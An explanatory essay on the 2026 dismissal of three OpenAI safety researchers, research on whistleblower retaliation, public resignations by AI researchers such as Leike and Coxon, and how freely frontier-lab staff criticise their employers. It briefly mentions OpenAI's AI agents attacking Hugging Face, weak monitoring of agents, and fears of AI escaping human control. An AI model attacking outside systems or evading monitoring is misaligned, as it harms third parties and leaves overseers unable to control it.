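| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he shared no secrets | The same comment on Signal |
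| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year before, and opened one sensitive message by mistake | The access itself was not a problem |

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and its safety committees. They denied being the source of *The Information*'s article and wrote that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time". They also said they had coordinated with board members and top executives when dealing with outsiders. Wang had told the executive about the email she opened. These details come from Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Balesni went further on X and wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety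 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The letter's recommendations were mild by comparison. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety staff keep talking to colleagues elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, so that employees would know what was allowed.

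OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. They agreed that the industry should keep its models monitorable and said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready, but they stood by the dismissals. They wrote that the investigation had "uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the note. OpenAI also told KJZZ that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

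Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni were in contact with Greenblatt and used disappearing messages, and that Wang opened an email meant for someone else. In its published statements, OpenAI has accused the three of mishandling information, a broader and vaguer charge than leaking to *The Information*.

OpenAI has not disclosed the further breach. If it was serious, such as passing on the design of an unreleased model, the researchers' denials would be false and the case would look very different. Because the chats were deleted, neither OpenAI nor Korbak and Balesni can use them to show whether they contained secrets. It is also not publicly known what OpenAI would have done if one of the three had refused to unlock a phone.

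### Congress, California and new rules for staff

On 29 October, twenty Democratic House members, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They sent 11 groups of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. Full answers would supply most of the missing evidence, but a letter from members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, does not oblige a company to answer.

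The lawmakers had reason to doubt OpenAI's candour because its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treated the dismissals as a warning against self-regulation. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral observer.

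California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accused the company of testing its models without proper safeguards and blamed an internal culture that put growth and speed above safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company had identified. Bonta is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, so a court could rule without considering why OpenAI dismissed anyone. The suit could still uncover records of how managers treated internal warnings.

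The same day, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, which partly answered the request for clearer rules. Under its agreement, one of the four, Apollo Research, may speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said assessors could ask to talk to other employees.

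A rule of this kind gives employees some protection, because someone who follows it can hardly be fired for using an unsanctioned channel. But the company also learns who wants to talk, which will discourage anyone whose concern is about her own managers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that all three dismissed researchers called the agreements a retreat from Altman's September promise to give outside assessors the same access as employees. Balesni recalled that in the week he left OpenAI, he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, given Altman's promise.

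### How to tell dissent from misconduct

Outsiders cannot observe a manager's motive, but they can ask whether the company would have dismissed an employee who did the same things but had never criticised it. If not, the stated reason is a pretext, even if the dismissed employee did break the rules. American courts judge this from circumstantial evidence: the timing of the dismissal, the reasons the employer recorded, whether those reasons changed, and how the employer treated comparable staff.

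The sooner a dismissal follows a complaint, the more likely it is that the two are linked. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that a gap of 20 months suggested no link. It also held that when an employer goes ahead with a step it was already considering, this is not evidence of retaliation.

The timing gives some support to the researchers' account. OpenAI dismissed them about five weeks after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, and during an argument over what outside auditors could see. Korbak believes he was dismissed because he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor AI agents.

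In its defence, OpenAI can point out that it tolerated months of open criticism, including Balesni's and Korbak's posts, and gave Korbak the METR assignment although he had views on METR's access. It dismissed the three only after a leak and a search of their phones. But the leak concerned the design that Balesni had been arguing against, so a genuine search for the leaker and an attempt to silence critics would both have led to the same people at about the same time.

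If an employer records a specific charge in writing when it dismisses someone, others can check it. Korbak says nobody told him what he had said to METR that was wrong, or when he had said it. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with its specific concerns and predicted that it would not.

OpenAI says that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. This is a normal policy, and a detailed public accusation could expose the company to a defamation claim or reveal the secret it was protecting. thezvi, which is mostly critical of OpenAI here, accepts that there can be legal, ethical and practical obstacles to explaining a justified dismissal. Those obstacles apply much less to a private letter telling each researcher what he or she had done, and by the researchers' account OpenAI sent no such letter. This is the weakest part of the company's case, though a cautious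 lawyer might advise the same silence even if the company were being honest.

Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI likewise holds the evidence about the dismissals and chooses how much of it to release.

When an employer changes its explanation for a researcher's departure, people reasonably suspect that it hasn't given the real one. Within days, Google described Gebru's departure as a resignation, tied its timing to her email, and then defended it with complaints about her paper.

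OpenAI's explanations have varied less. It has cited policies on sensitive information since its first statement, and three people can break such policies in different ways. Only the details have changed. Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI's leaders cited disappearing messages, and the company later said that Signal was not the whole reason. Wang's case is the hardest to reconcile with this explanation. She says she lost her job for accessing an executive's email, but OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. Both could be true if OpenAI objected to how she used what she read, but she says that she shared nothing and reported the mistake immediately. OpenAI then referred to a further breach without describing it, so nobody outside the company can compare it with the earlier reasons.

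Comparing how OpenAI treated similar staff is the test that comes closest to showing whether researchers were dismissed for raising concerns, but it is also the one for which the public has the least evidence. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If many OpenAI employees used them with outsiders and only prominent safety advocates were dismissed, his case would be strong. OpenAI could rebut it by showing that it had dismissed non-critics for similar breaches.

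There is some evidence that OpenAI enforces its confidentiality rules consistently. *Wired* reported in February 2026 that the company had fired an employee for using its confidential information on online prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Nobody suggested that this person was a safety critic. But the comparison is loose, because the employee stood to profit from the information, whereas Korbak and Balesni say they were doing their jobs. Aschenbrenner's dismissal is closer, because he too had shared a document with outside researchers. OpenAI could cite his case as proof of consistency, but its critics see a second safety researcher who had annoyed the leadership and lost his job over contact with outsiders.

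Even if critics were clearly overrepresented among dismissed employees, that would not prove retaliation. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are outspoken about safety, and each year it dismisses 2 per cent of ordinary staff for mishandling information. Safety researchers deal with outsiders far more than most engineers do. If that makes the outspoken employees five times as likely to mishandle information, the company will dismiss 10 of them and 18 of the other 900. Critics would then be a tenth of the staff but more than a third of those dismissed, even if no manager had retaliated. A fair test would compare critics with employees who have the same outside contacts but have never complained.

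OpenAI says that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. It also questioned people other than the three in the leak inquiry. Some details about those people would be more informative than any of OpenAI's statements so far: how many used Signal, what the investigators found on their phones, and who kept their jobs.

On the evidence available, the researchers have the stronger argument on written reasons, and OpenAI has a reasonable answer on timing. The other two tests depend on records that only OpenAI holds. It is therefore fair to say that OpenAI dismissed three people who had raised safety concerns, but too early to say that it dismissed them for doing so. Aschenbrenner's account also suggests a possibility that neither side of the 2026 dispute has much reason to mention: a real but minor breach, for which a less troublesome employee would have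 received a warning.

### How often employers punish whistleblowers

Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how common retaliation is. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits, screened out weak ones, and traced who had first exposed each fraud. Employees made 17 per cent of the detections, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, 7 per cent.

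Among named employees who exposed major frauds, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost significant responsibilities as a result. The figure relies on their own accounts and covers a small and unusual group, although it is often quoted as the risk of speaking up. An employee whose manager listened and fixed the problem would not be in the sample, because there would have been no scandal to study.

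Surveys of ordinary workplaces usually find lower rates. A team led by A. J. Brown surveyed 7,663 public servants in 118 Australian agencies for *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008). About 22 per cent of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly for it. In the United States, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit that surveys employees about conduct at work, found a similar rate in 2013. Its figure rose to 44 per cent in 2017 and 79 per cent in 2020. The rise probably reflects changes in the survey as well as in behaviour. The count includes slights such as being ignored by a supervisor, and few of the people counted lost their jobs.

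*Whistleblowing in Organizations*, by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran (2005), pooled 26 samples with a total of 18,781 people. It found that the circumstances of a report predicted retaliation better than the reporter's personal characteristics did. Employees who went outside the organisation tended to fare worse than those who reported internally. This loosely fits the AI cases, since Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all lost their jobs in disputes over contact with outsiders. But employers have more legitimate reasons to worry about disclosures to outsiders than about complaints to a manager, so a higher rate of punishment doesn't by itself show that their stated reasons are pretexts.

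Employees who allege retaliation seldom prove it. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined the first three years of decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. Investigators decided for the employee in only 3.6 per cent of cases. Many of the other claims failed because the law did not cover the employee or the complaint, so the low rate does not mean that the other employers were innocent.

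None of these studies measures how often companies that dismiss critics do so because of the criticism, which an outsider would need to know to judge a case like OpenAI's. The AI cases also differ from the ones studied because fraud is illegal, while building a model whose reasoning people cannot read is legal. An AI researcher can also usually find another well-paid job, so dismissal is less ruinous for her than it was for an accountant who exposed a fraud in 2001.

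The financial loss from being fired affects who speaks up. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, using changes in unemployment benefits across American states. When a state raised its benefits, which reduced that loss, more employees reported safety violations at their workplaces.

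## Why do so many warnings come from people who have just resigned?

A company cannot dismiss someone who has already left, and a researcher who resigns gives up her unvested shares whatever she says afterwards. Resigning therefore removes most of the immediate penalties for criticising an employer. Current staff do warn about AI in public. Over a thousand signed the July 2026 letter on slowing development, many more than have ever resigned in protest. But that letter was about the whole industry, and people who say that their own company is part of the danger tend to say so when they resign.

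### Geoffrey Hinton and Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 at 75. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He had not signed either of two open letters about AI risk that researchers circulated that spring, and said he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he quit.

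Hinton thought the article implied that he had left to attack Google, and he corrected it on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that Google "has acted very responsibly".

He also told *MIT Technology Review* that he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering lots of details. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, he said that he retired mainly because of his age and that the wish to speak freely affected only the timing. Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety as he liked. But he felt that employees of a big company censor themselves anyway, because it seems wrong to damage their employer even if they could get away with it.

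By this account, Hinton kept quiet out of loyalty, which neither a law against retaliation nor a better contract would have changed. He may have stayed loyal after he left, so his praise of Google deserves as much scrutiny as a former employee's complaints would. Meredith Whittaker, who had left Google after organising protests there, criticised him for not supporting colleagues who had spoken up earlier.

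### Leike, Brundage and Sharma

Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. In 2023, the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Days after resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. *Fortune* later reported, citing unnamed people, that the team never received the promised share.

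Sutskever resigned within hours of Leike. He had voted to remove Altman six months earlier, but when he left he said he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. He was more senior than Leike and almost certainly richer, so money and rank alone do not make people speak out.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, left that October after six years and explained why at length. He wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry, publish more freely, and be less biased, which he thought was difficult while working closely with colleagues every day. He accepted that a company could reasonably restrict what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but had come to find them too restrictive. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier AI company was ready for AGI, that the world wasn't ready either, and that this was not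 a controversial view among OpenAI's leaders.

Mrinank Sharma's reasons are the least clear. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he had worked at Anthropic since 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from early 2025. His work included defences against terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. In February 2026 he published his farewell letter to colleagues, which warned that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say why he was leaving. He planned to study poetry. Readers could take the letter as an accusation against Anthropic or as a remark about people in general, and it made no specific claim that the company could answer.

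### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon was 27 and almost unknown when he announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge, traded commodities, and joined OpenAI in 2023 through a programme for researchers new to AI, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. A friend once urged him to stop because the work might endanger the world. Coxon carried on, assuming that governments would slow development if necessary.

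He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he found the company's safety efforts sincere. But he came to believe that no company could build AGI responsibly unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as careful.

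He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with him the next day.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months with no shares, because they begin to vest after six. He still held equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight.

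Coxon said he had not witnessed misconduct at Anthropic, though the words "gambling with our lives" might suggest it on their own. He objected to the project itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon never called the safety work at either company fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He is a public dissenter in the terms used earlier, and he rejects the label of whistleblower, saying he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what researchers tell each other.

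Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the following evening. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's farewell and roughly 1 million for Sharma's. X can count the same person more than once, so the post had far fewer readers than views. Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped, because the public had turned against the industry's data centres earlier in the year. He also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his warning.

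On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council, "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The council was considering a "kill switch" to shut down rogue systems. Coxon thought one might help in the short term but wanted frontier development to slow down. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) reports that he also called it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path, which could end in extinction.

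Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent representatives to the same hearing. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, concluded that none of them could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. They may have had honest reasons for not giving a number, since estimates vary widely and a representative under oath commits the whole company. Coxon, by contrast, could give a personal opinion.

### What the five cases can show

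| | Age on leaving | Position | Time at the company | Shares in that company | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 75 | Senior researcher | 10 years | Probably vested | Retirement and public speaking |
| Leike | 30s | Joint head of a research team | 3 years | Probably partly vested | Anthropic, within two weeks |
| Brundage | 30s | Senior adviser | 6 years | Probably mostly vested | Independent policy work |
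| Sharma | Not reported | Head of a research team | 2 to 3 years | Probably partly vested | Poetry |
| Coxon | 27 | Researcher | 4 months | None vested | Said he was leaving the industry |

Four of the five had spent years at their companies, reached senior posts and probably earned a good deal of equity. Hinton and two of his students had also sold a small company to Google for $44 million. One could conclude that people speak once they can afford to, and that Coxon is the exception.

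But Coxon is only a partial exception. He had OpenAI equity from his years there, so he was not giving up all his wealth. What he lost by leaving Anthropic two months early depends on its vesting schedule. If shares vest evenly over four years, with the first vesting after six months, he would have received an eighth of his award by waiting until then. He would still have lost the other seven-eighths when he resigned. The eighth may have been worth a lot, however, since Nolan reports that Anthropic hoped to list its shares as early as mid-October at a value of up to nearly 2 trillion dollars.

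The table lists only five people, all of whom spoke, so it cannot show what makes people speak. It leaves out any researcher who was as alarmed as Coxon but stayed for the shares, and any who left and said nothing. Perhaps most wealthy people who leave are silent too, as Sutskever largely was about OpenAI. A better test would cover every researcher who left a frontier AI company over several years, whether or not they spoke, and check whether criticism becomes more common just after shares vest or after a share sale. The companies have the vesting dates, but none has published them.

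The cases rule out some simple explanations. Coxon resigned and spoke without waiting for the next vesting date. Hinton held back in public even though his employer was urging him to stay and work on safety. Brundage left partly because he doubted his own impartiality, which no change in OpenAI's contracts would have fixed.

Resignations can also distort impressions of what researchers believe. Suppose three members of a ten-person team put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent and the other seven put it at 10 per cent. If the three resign and give interviews, the average estimate inside the company drops from 22 to 10 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new, and the public hears mostly from people who say 50 per cent. Managers will think the people who left are extreme, and will seem complacent to them.

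Something like this may be happening with Coxon, whose estimate is higher than many in the field would give. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Nolan, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question mentioned losing control. The survey is four years old and asked a different question from the one Coxon answered, since people could lose control of AI without dying out. But it is still a reason not to treat Coxon, the best-known leaver, as typical.

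### Do former employees have other motives?

Critics often say that people who resign in public want attention. Gizmodo wrote drily of Coxon's "media tour" and expressed astonishment that such familiar claims had caused a stir. Some supporters of faster development go further and, according to Hindustan Times, see his exit as part of a coordinated plot to bring in global regulation that would favour the biggest companies.

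Coxon says that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified his post. So there was some coordination, but companies also plan their announcements and ask friends to share them, and an honest critic would do the same. The newsletter Obsolete argues that no artificial campaign could produce over 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a good reason to think the audience was real, but it doesn't show how the post was planned.

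The charge of attention-seeking is a poor fit for most people who resign and speak out. Coxon had barely any online presence before September and told Hindustan Times that the response surprised him. Sharma's letter drew a small fraction of the attention Coxon received, and he turned to poetry. Anyone who wants to warn the public has to seek its attention, so doing so doesn't show whether a critic is sincere or vain.

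A more serious objection is that the critic may have a financial interest. Leike joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, 11 days after accusing OpenAI of neglecting safety. If customers and researchers believed him, his new employer would benefit. The accusation may still be true, and *Fortune*'s unnamed sources supported the part about computing power. But readers could have judged his farewell better if they had known where he would work next.

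Coxon's OpenAI equity gives him a stake in a competitor of Anthropic, so an attack on Anthropic alone might have made him richer. But he attacked both companies, and was in one respect harsher about OpenAI, whose staff he thought had not understood what was at stake. The slowdown he wants would probably reduce the value of his equity. He might profit only if regulation shut out newcomers and protected the leading companies, as his critics describe. He could have made money more directly by waiting two months for his first Anthropic shares.

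The third objection, that former employees no longer know what is going on, becomes stronger the longer they have been gone. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two and a half years before he testified alongside Coxon in New York. Training methods and safety tests have changed a lot since they left. Coxon's knowledge was recent, but he had spent only four months at Anthropic and specialised in building models, so he is not an obvious authority on how well its safety work is going.

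Whether a former employee's information is out of date matters more for some claims than for others. Leike's statement about computing power concerned a particular period, so the passage of time doesn't affect its accuracy. Coxon's report of what his colleagues feared could go out of date, but people still in the industry confirmed it within a day or so. Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and said he was not speaking for the company. A former employee's view of how a company tests its latest model deserves much less weight, unless she left very recently. Even then, her confidentiality agreement probably forbids her to describe the tests.

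### The case for staying

Many researchers who share these fears have stayed, or even joined. They usually argue that frontier AI will be built anyway, so it is better for careful people to build it. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said that researchers at both companies can see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a more practical version of the argument in *Ten People on the Inside* (2025). He imagined a company that is in a hurry and has little interest in the danger of losing control of its models, but where about ten employees take that danger seriously. They could still put in place safeguards that used little computing power and did not get in their colleagues' way, but nobody would do this if all ten resigned. Later that year, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained a similar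 decision about his own career in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thought AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He joined Anthropic because he hoped to do more good by helping to shape the character of its models than by staying outside.

Even some people who resigned have encouraged others to stay. Leike ended his farewell by telling OpenAI's employees that they could change its culture and that he was counting on them. Brundage wrote that working at OpenAI was one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do.

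Hinton identified a weakness in the argument for staying to have influence. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that if he had not done the work, somebody else would have. The same reasoning can justify staying through almost any decision, because a less careful replacement is always conceivable. Managers also have little reason to listen to an employee who will never leave, since she cannot credibly threaten to resign. Someone who stays for influence could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her resign and telling a colleague.

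Staying can also mean keeping quiet. Shlegeris's ten employees can do their work only while their managers tolerate them, so each has a reason to avoid public criticism. Their silence may be worth it if the safeguards work. But outsiders cannot see the safeguards or the private arguments, so they cannot easily tell whether employees who stay quiet have any influence.

According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon accepted that one person's resignation may achieve little and saw his own as one more insider's voice. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he also wanted companies to coordinate and perhaps to pause improvements to their models for a time. Nolan describes him as urging other researchers to follow his lead, but the passage she quotes asks them to "call for different conditions",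 which they could do without resigning. Companies could replace one researcher in a week, but they would find it much harder to replace several hundred who made the same demand together, so a group that large could be heard without leaving.

Joe Benton found a position between the two when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, which examines several companies' models. He has since written on X that AI companies are racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this". At METR he can say so without criticising his own employer, and he may still see some of what insiders see, though METR depends on the companies for that access.

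## What can current employees say in public?

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote on X that "Jacob is correct here". He added that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans, and that he personally put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. Stanciuc also quotes Hubinger's view that Anthropic was making an honest effort but had no plan so far for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

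There is no report that Anthropic punished Hubinger. He is a senior researcher, so his case may not show what a new engineer could say without being punished, but many less prominent employees have also signed warnings.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then move faster than people can understand or control the results. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace this work.

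The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development later if that proves necessary, although news reports often described the letter as a call for a slowdown. This request allowed people who disagree about a great deal to sign. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google signed while warning that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even "an indefinite ban on AI development".

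*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the letter's signatory list from launch day, has 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324, and it had reached 1,386 by the time Jasmine Wang posted about the letter, shortly before OpenAI dismissed her.

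Signing was safer than it might sound because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within a day or so, but mentions no such endorsement from Google or Meta.

The 1,386 signatories appear to have been a smaller share of all staff at frontier AI companies than the 8 to 10 per cent Wang guessed. That guess implies a total of about 13,900 to 17,300 employees, but Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, counted 26,259 on LinkedIn at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone. Even if every signatory had worked at one of those three, they would have made up only 5.3 per cent of that total. Trask's own estimate at launch was about 4 per cent.

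The guess fits Anthropic, where Trask found that 9.8 per cent had signed, but is far too high for OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and Google DeepMind (1.9 per cent). The DeepMind figure may be too high, because Trask seems to have divided the number of signatories by DeepMind's staff alone, although any Google employee could sign. Wang may have meant only researchers and engineers. But the signatories included a recruiter and an account executive, so a fair calculation would have to exclude such people from both the signatories and the total staff. thezvi believes that the share was much higher among the best-known researchers.

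### The frominside.ai interviews

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI might evade human control, has filmed 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and published 12 of them on its website frominside.ai, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, a figure he considers absurdly high. He says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces the danger.

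Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares humanity's odds to a coin toss. He also told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much the race is a coordination problem, since they could stop unilaterally. His view contradicts a premise of the July letter, and he blames the companies more than Nanda does.

Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The only person from Anthropic in the series is Jeffrey Ladish, who left in 2022 and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, launched Palisade. Palisade said in an appeal for donations that it was building a communications team to reach the public through video. The interviews are good evidence that people at Google DeepMind can say such things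 under their own names, but they don't show how many of their colleagues agree.

### Where tolerance appears to end

Employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta now run little visible risk by saying that AI is dangerous or that the industry is moving too fast. Chief executives say so too. Sam Altman said on a podcast after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

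Criticism of one's own employer is rarer and usually mild. Seventy signatories had left comments on the July letter by the end of launch day, and the plainest criticism of an employer came from Swante Scholz of Google, who wrote "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, was describing the whole industry when she called trying to build machines smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did, and he kept his job for a time.

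The comments contain few details. No OpenAI employee who commented mentioned the Hugging Face attack, although the company had admitted its part in it a week earlier. Only Walker Smith, who worked at Meta, mentioned it. Some OpenAI employees may have written their comments before the news broke, and others may have thought the subject too obvious to repeat. On X, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy wrote only that "recent events" showed a need to spend more on alignment.

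Employees who reveal confidential facts to the public almost always do so anonymously. The two employees who had warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring spoke anonymously to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) for *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI staff also told the reporters that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. Such details let outsiders hold particular managers responsible, and none of the signed comments included any.

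Current employees can sometimes speak publicly when the facts suit their company, or at least don't embarrass it. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote under his own name that AI models do more of his team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Anthropic had published its own research on the subject the month before.

OpenAI tolerated open criticism from Korbak and Mikita Balesni for months, and the dispute over their dismissals is about private contact with outside researchers. In a post quoted by KJZZ, Wang wrote that the lesson for her former colleagues was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. But if it tolerates public criticism and not private outside contact, an employee takes less risk by saying publicly that AI may kill everyone than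 by telling an evaluator in confidence which test records to ask for.

The companies differ, though the evidence is thin for some of them.

| Company | Signatories at launch | Share of staff, by Trask's count | Support from the top | Example of criticism by a named employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Company endorsed the letter; chief executive signed | Hubinger: no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
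| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Company endorsed the letter; chief scientist signed | Korbak: unhappy with much of what OpenAI does |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% | Senior staff signed | Scholz: the company adds to a dangerous race |
| Meta | 62 | Not estimated | Chief scientist signed | Michael Tontchev: controls are "not on track to be ready" (about the whole field) |
| xAI | None reported | Not estimated | None reported | None reported |

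Anthropic's higher share does not prove that its staff are freer to speak, because they were agreeing with their chief executive and the company attracts people who already worry about AI. Hubinger's reply is better evidence of that freedom, since he admitted a weakness that Anthropic had commercial reasons to play down.

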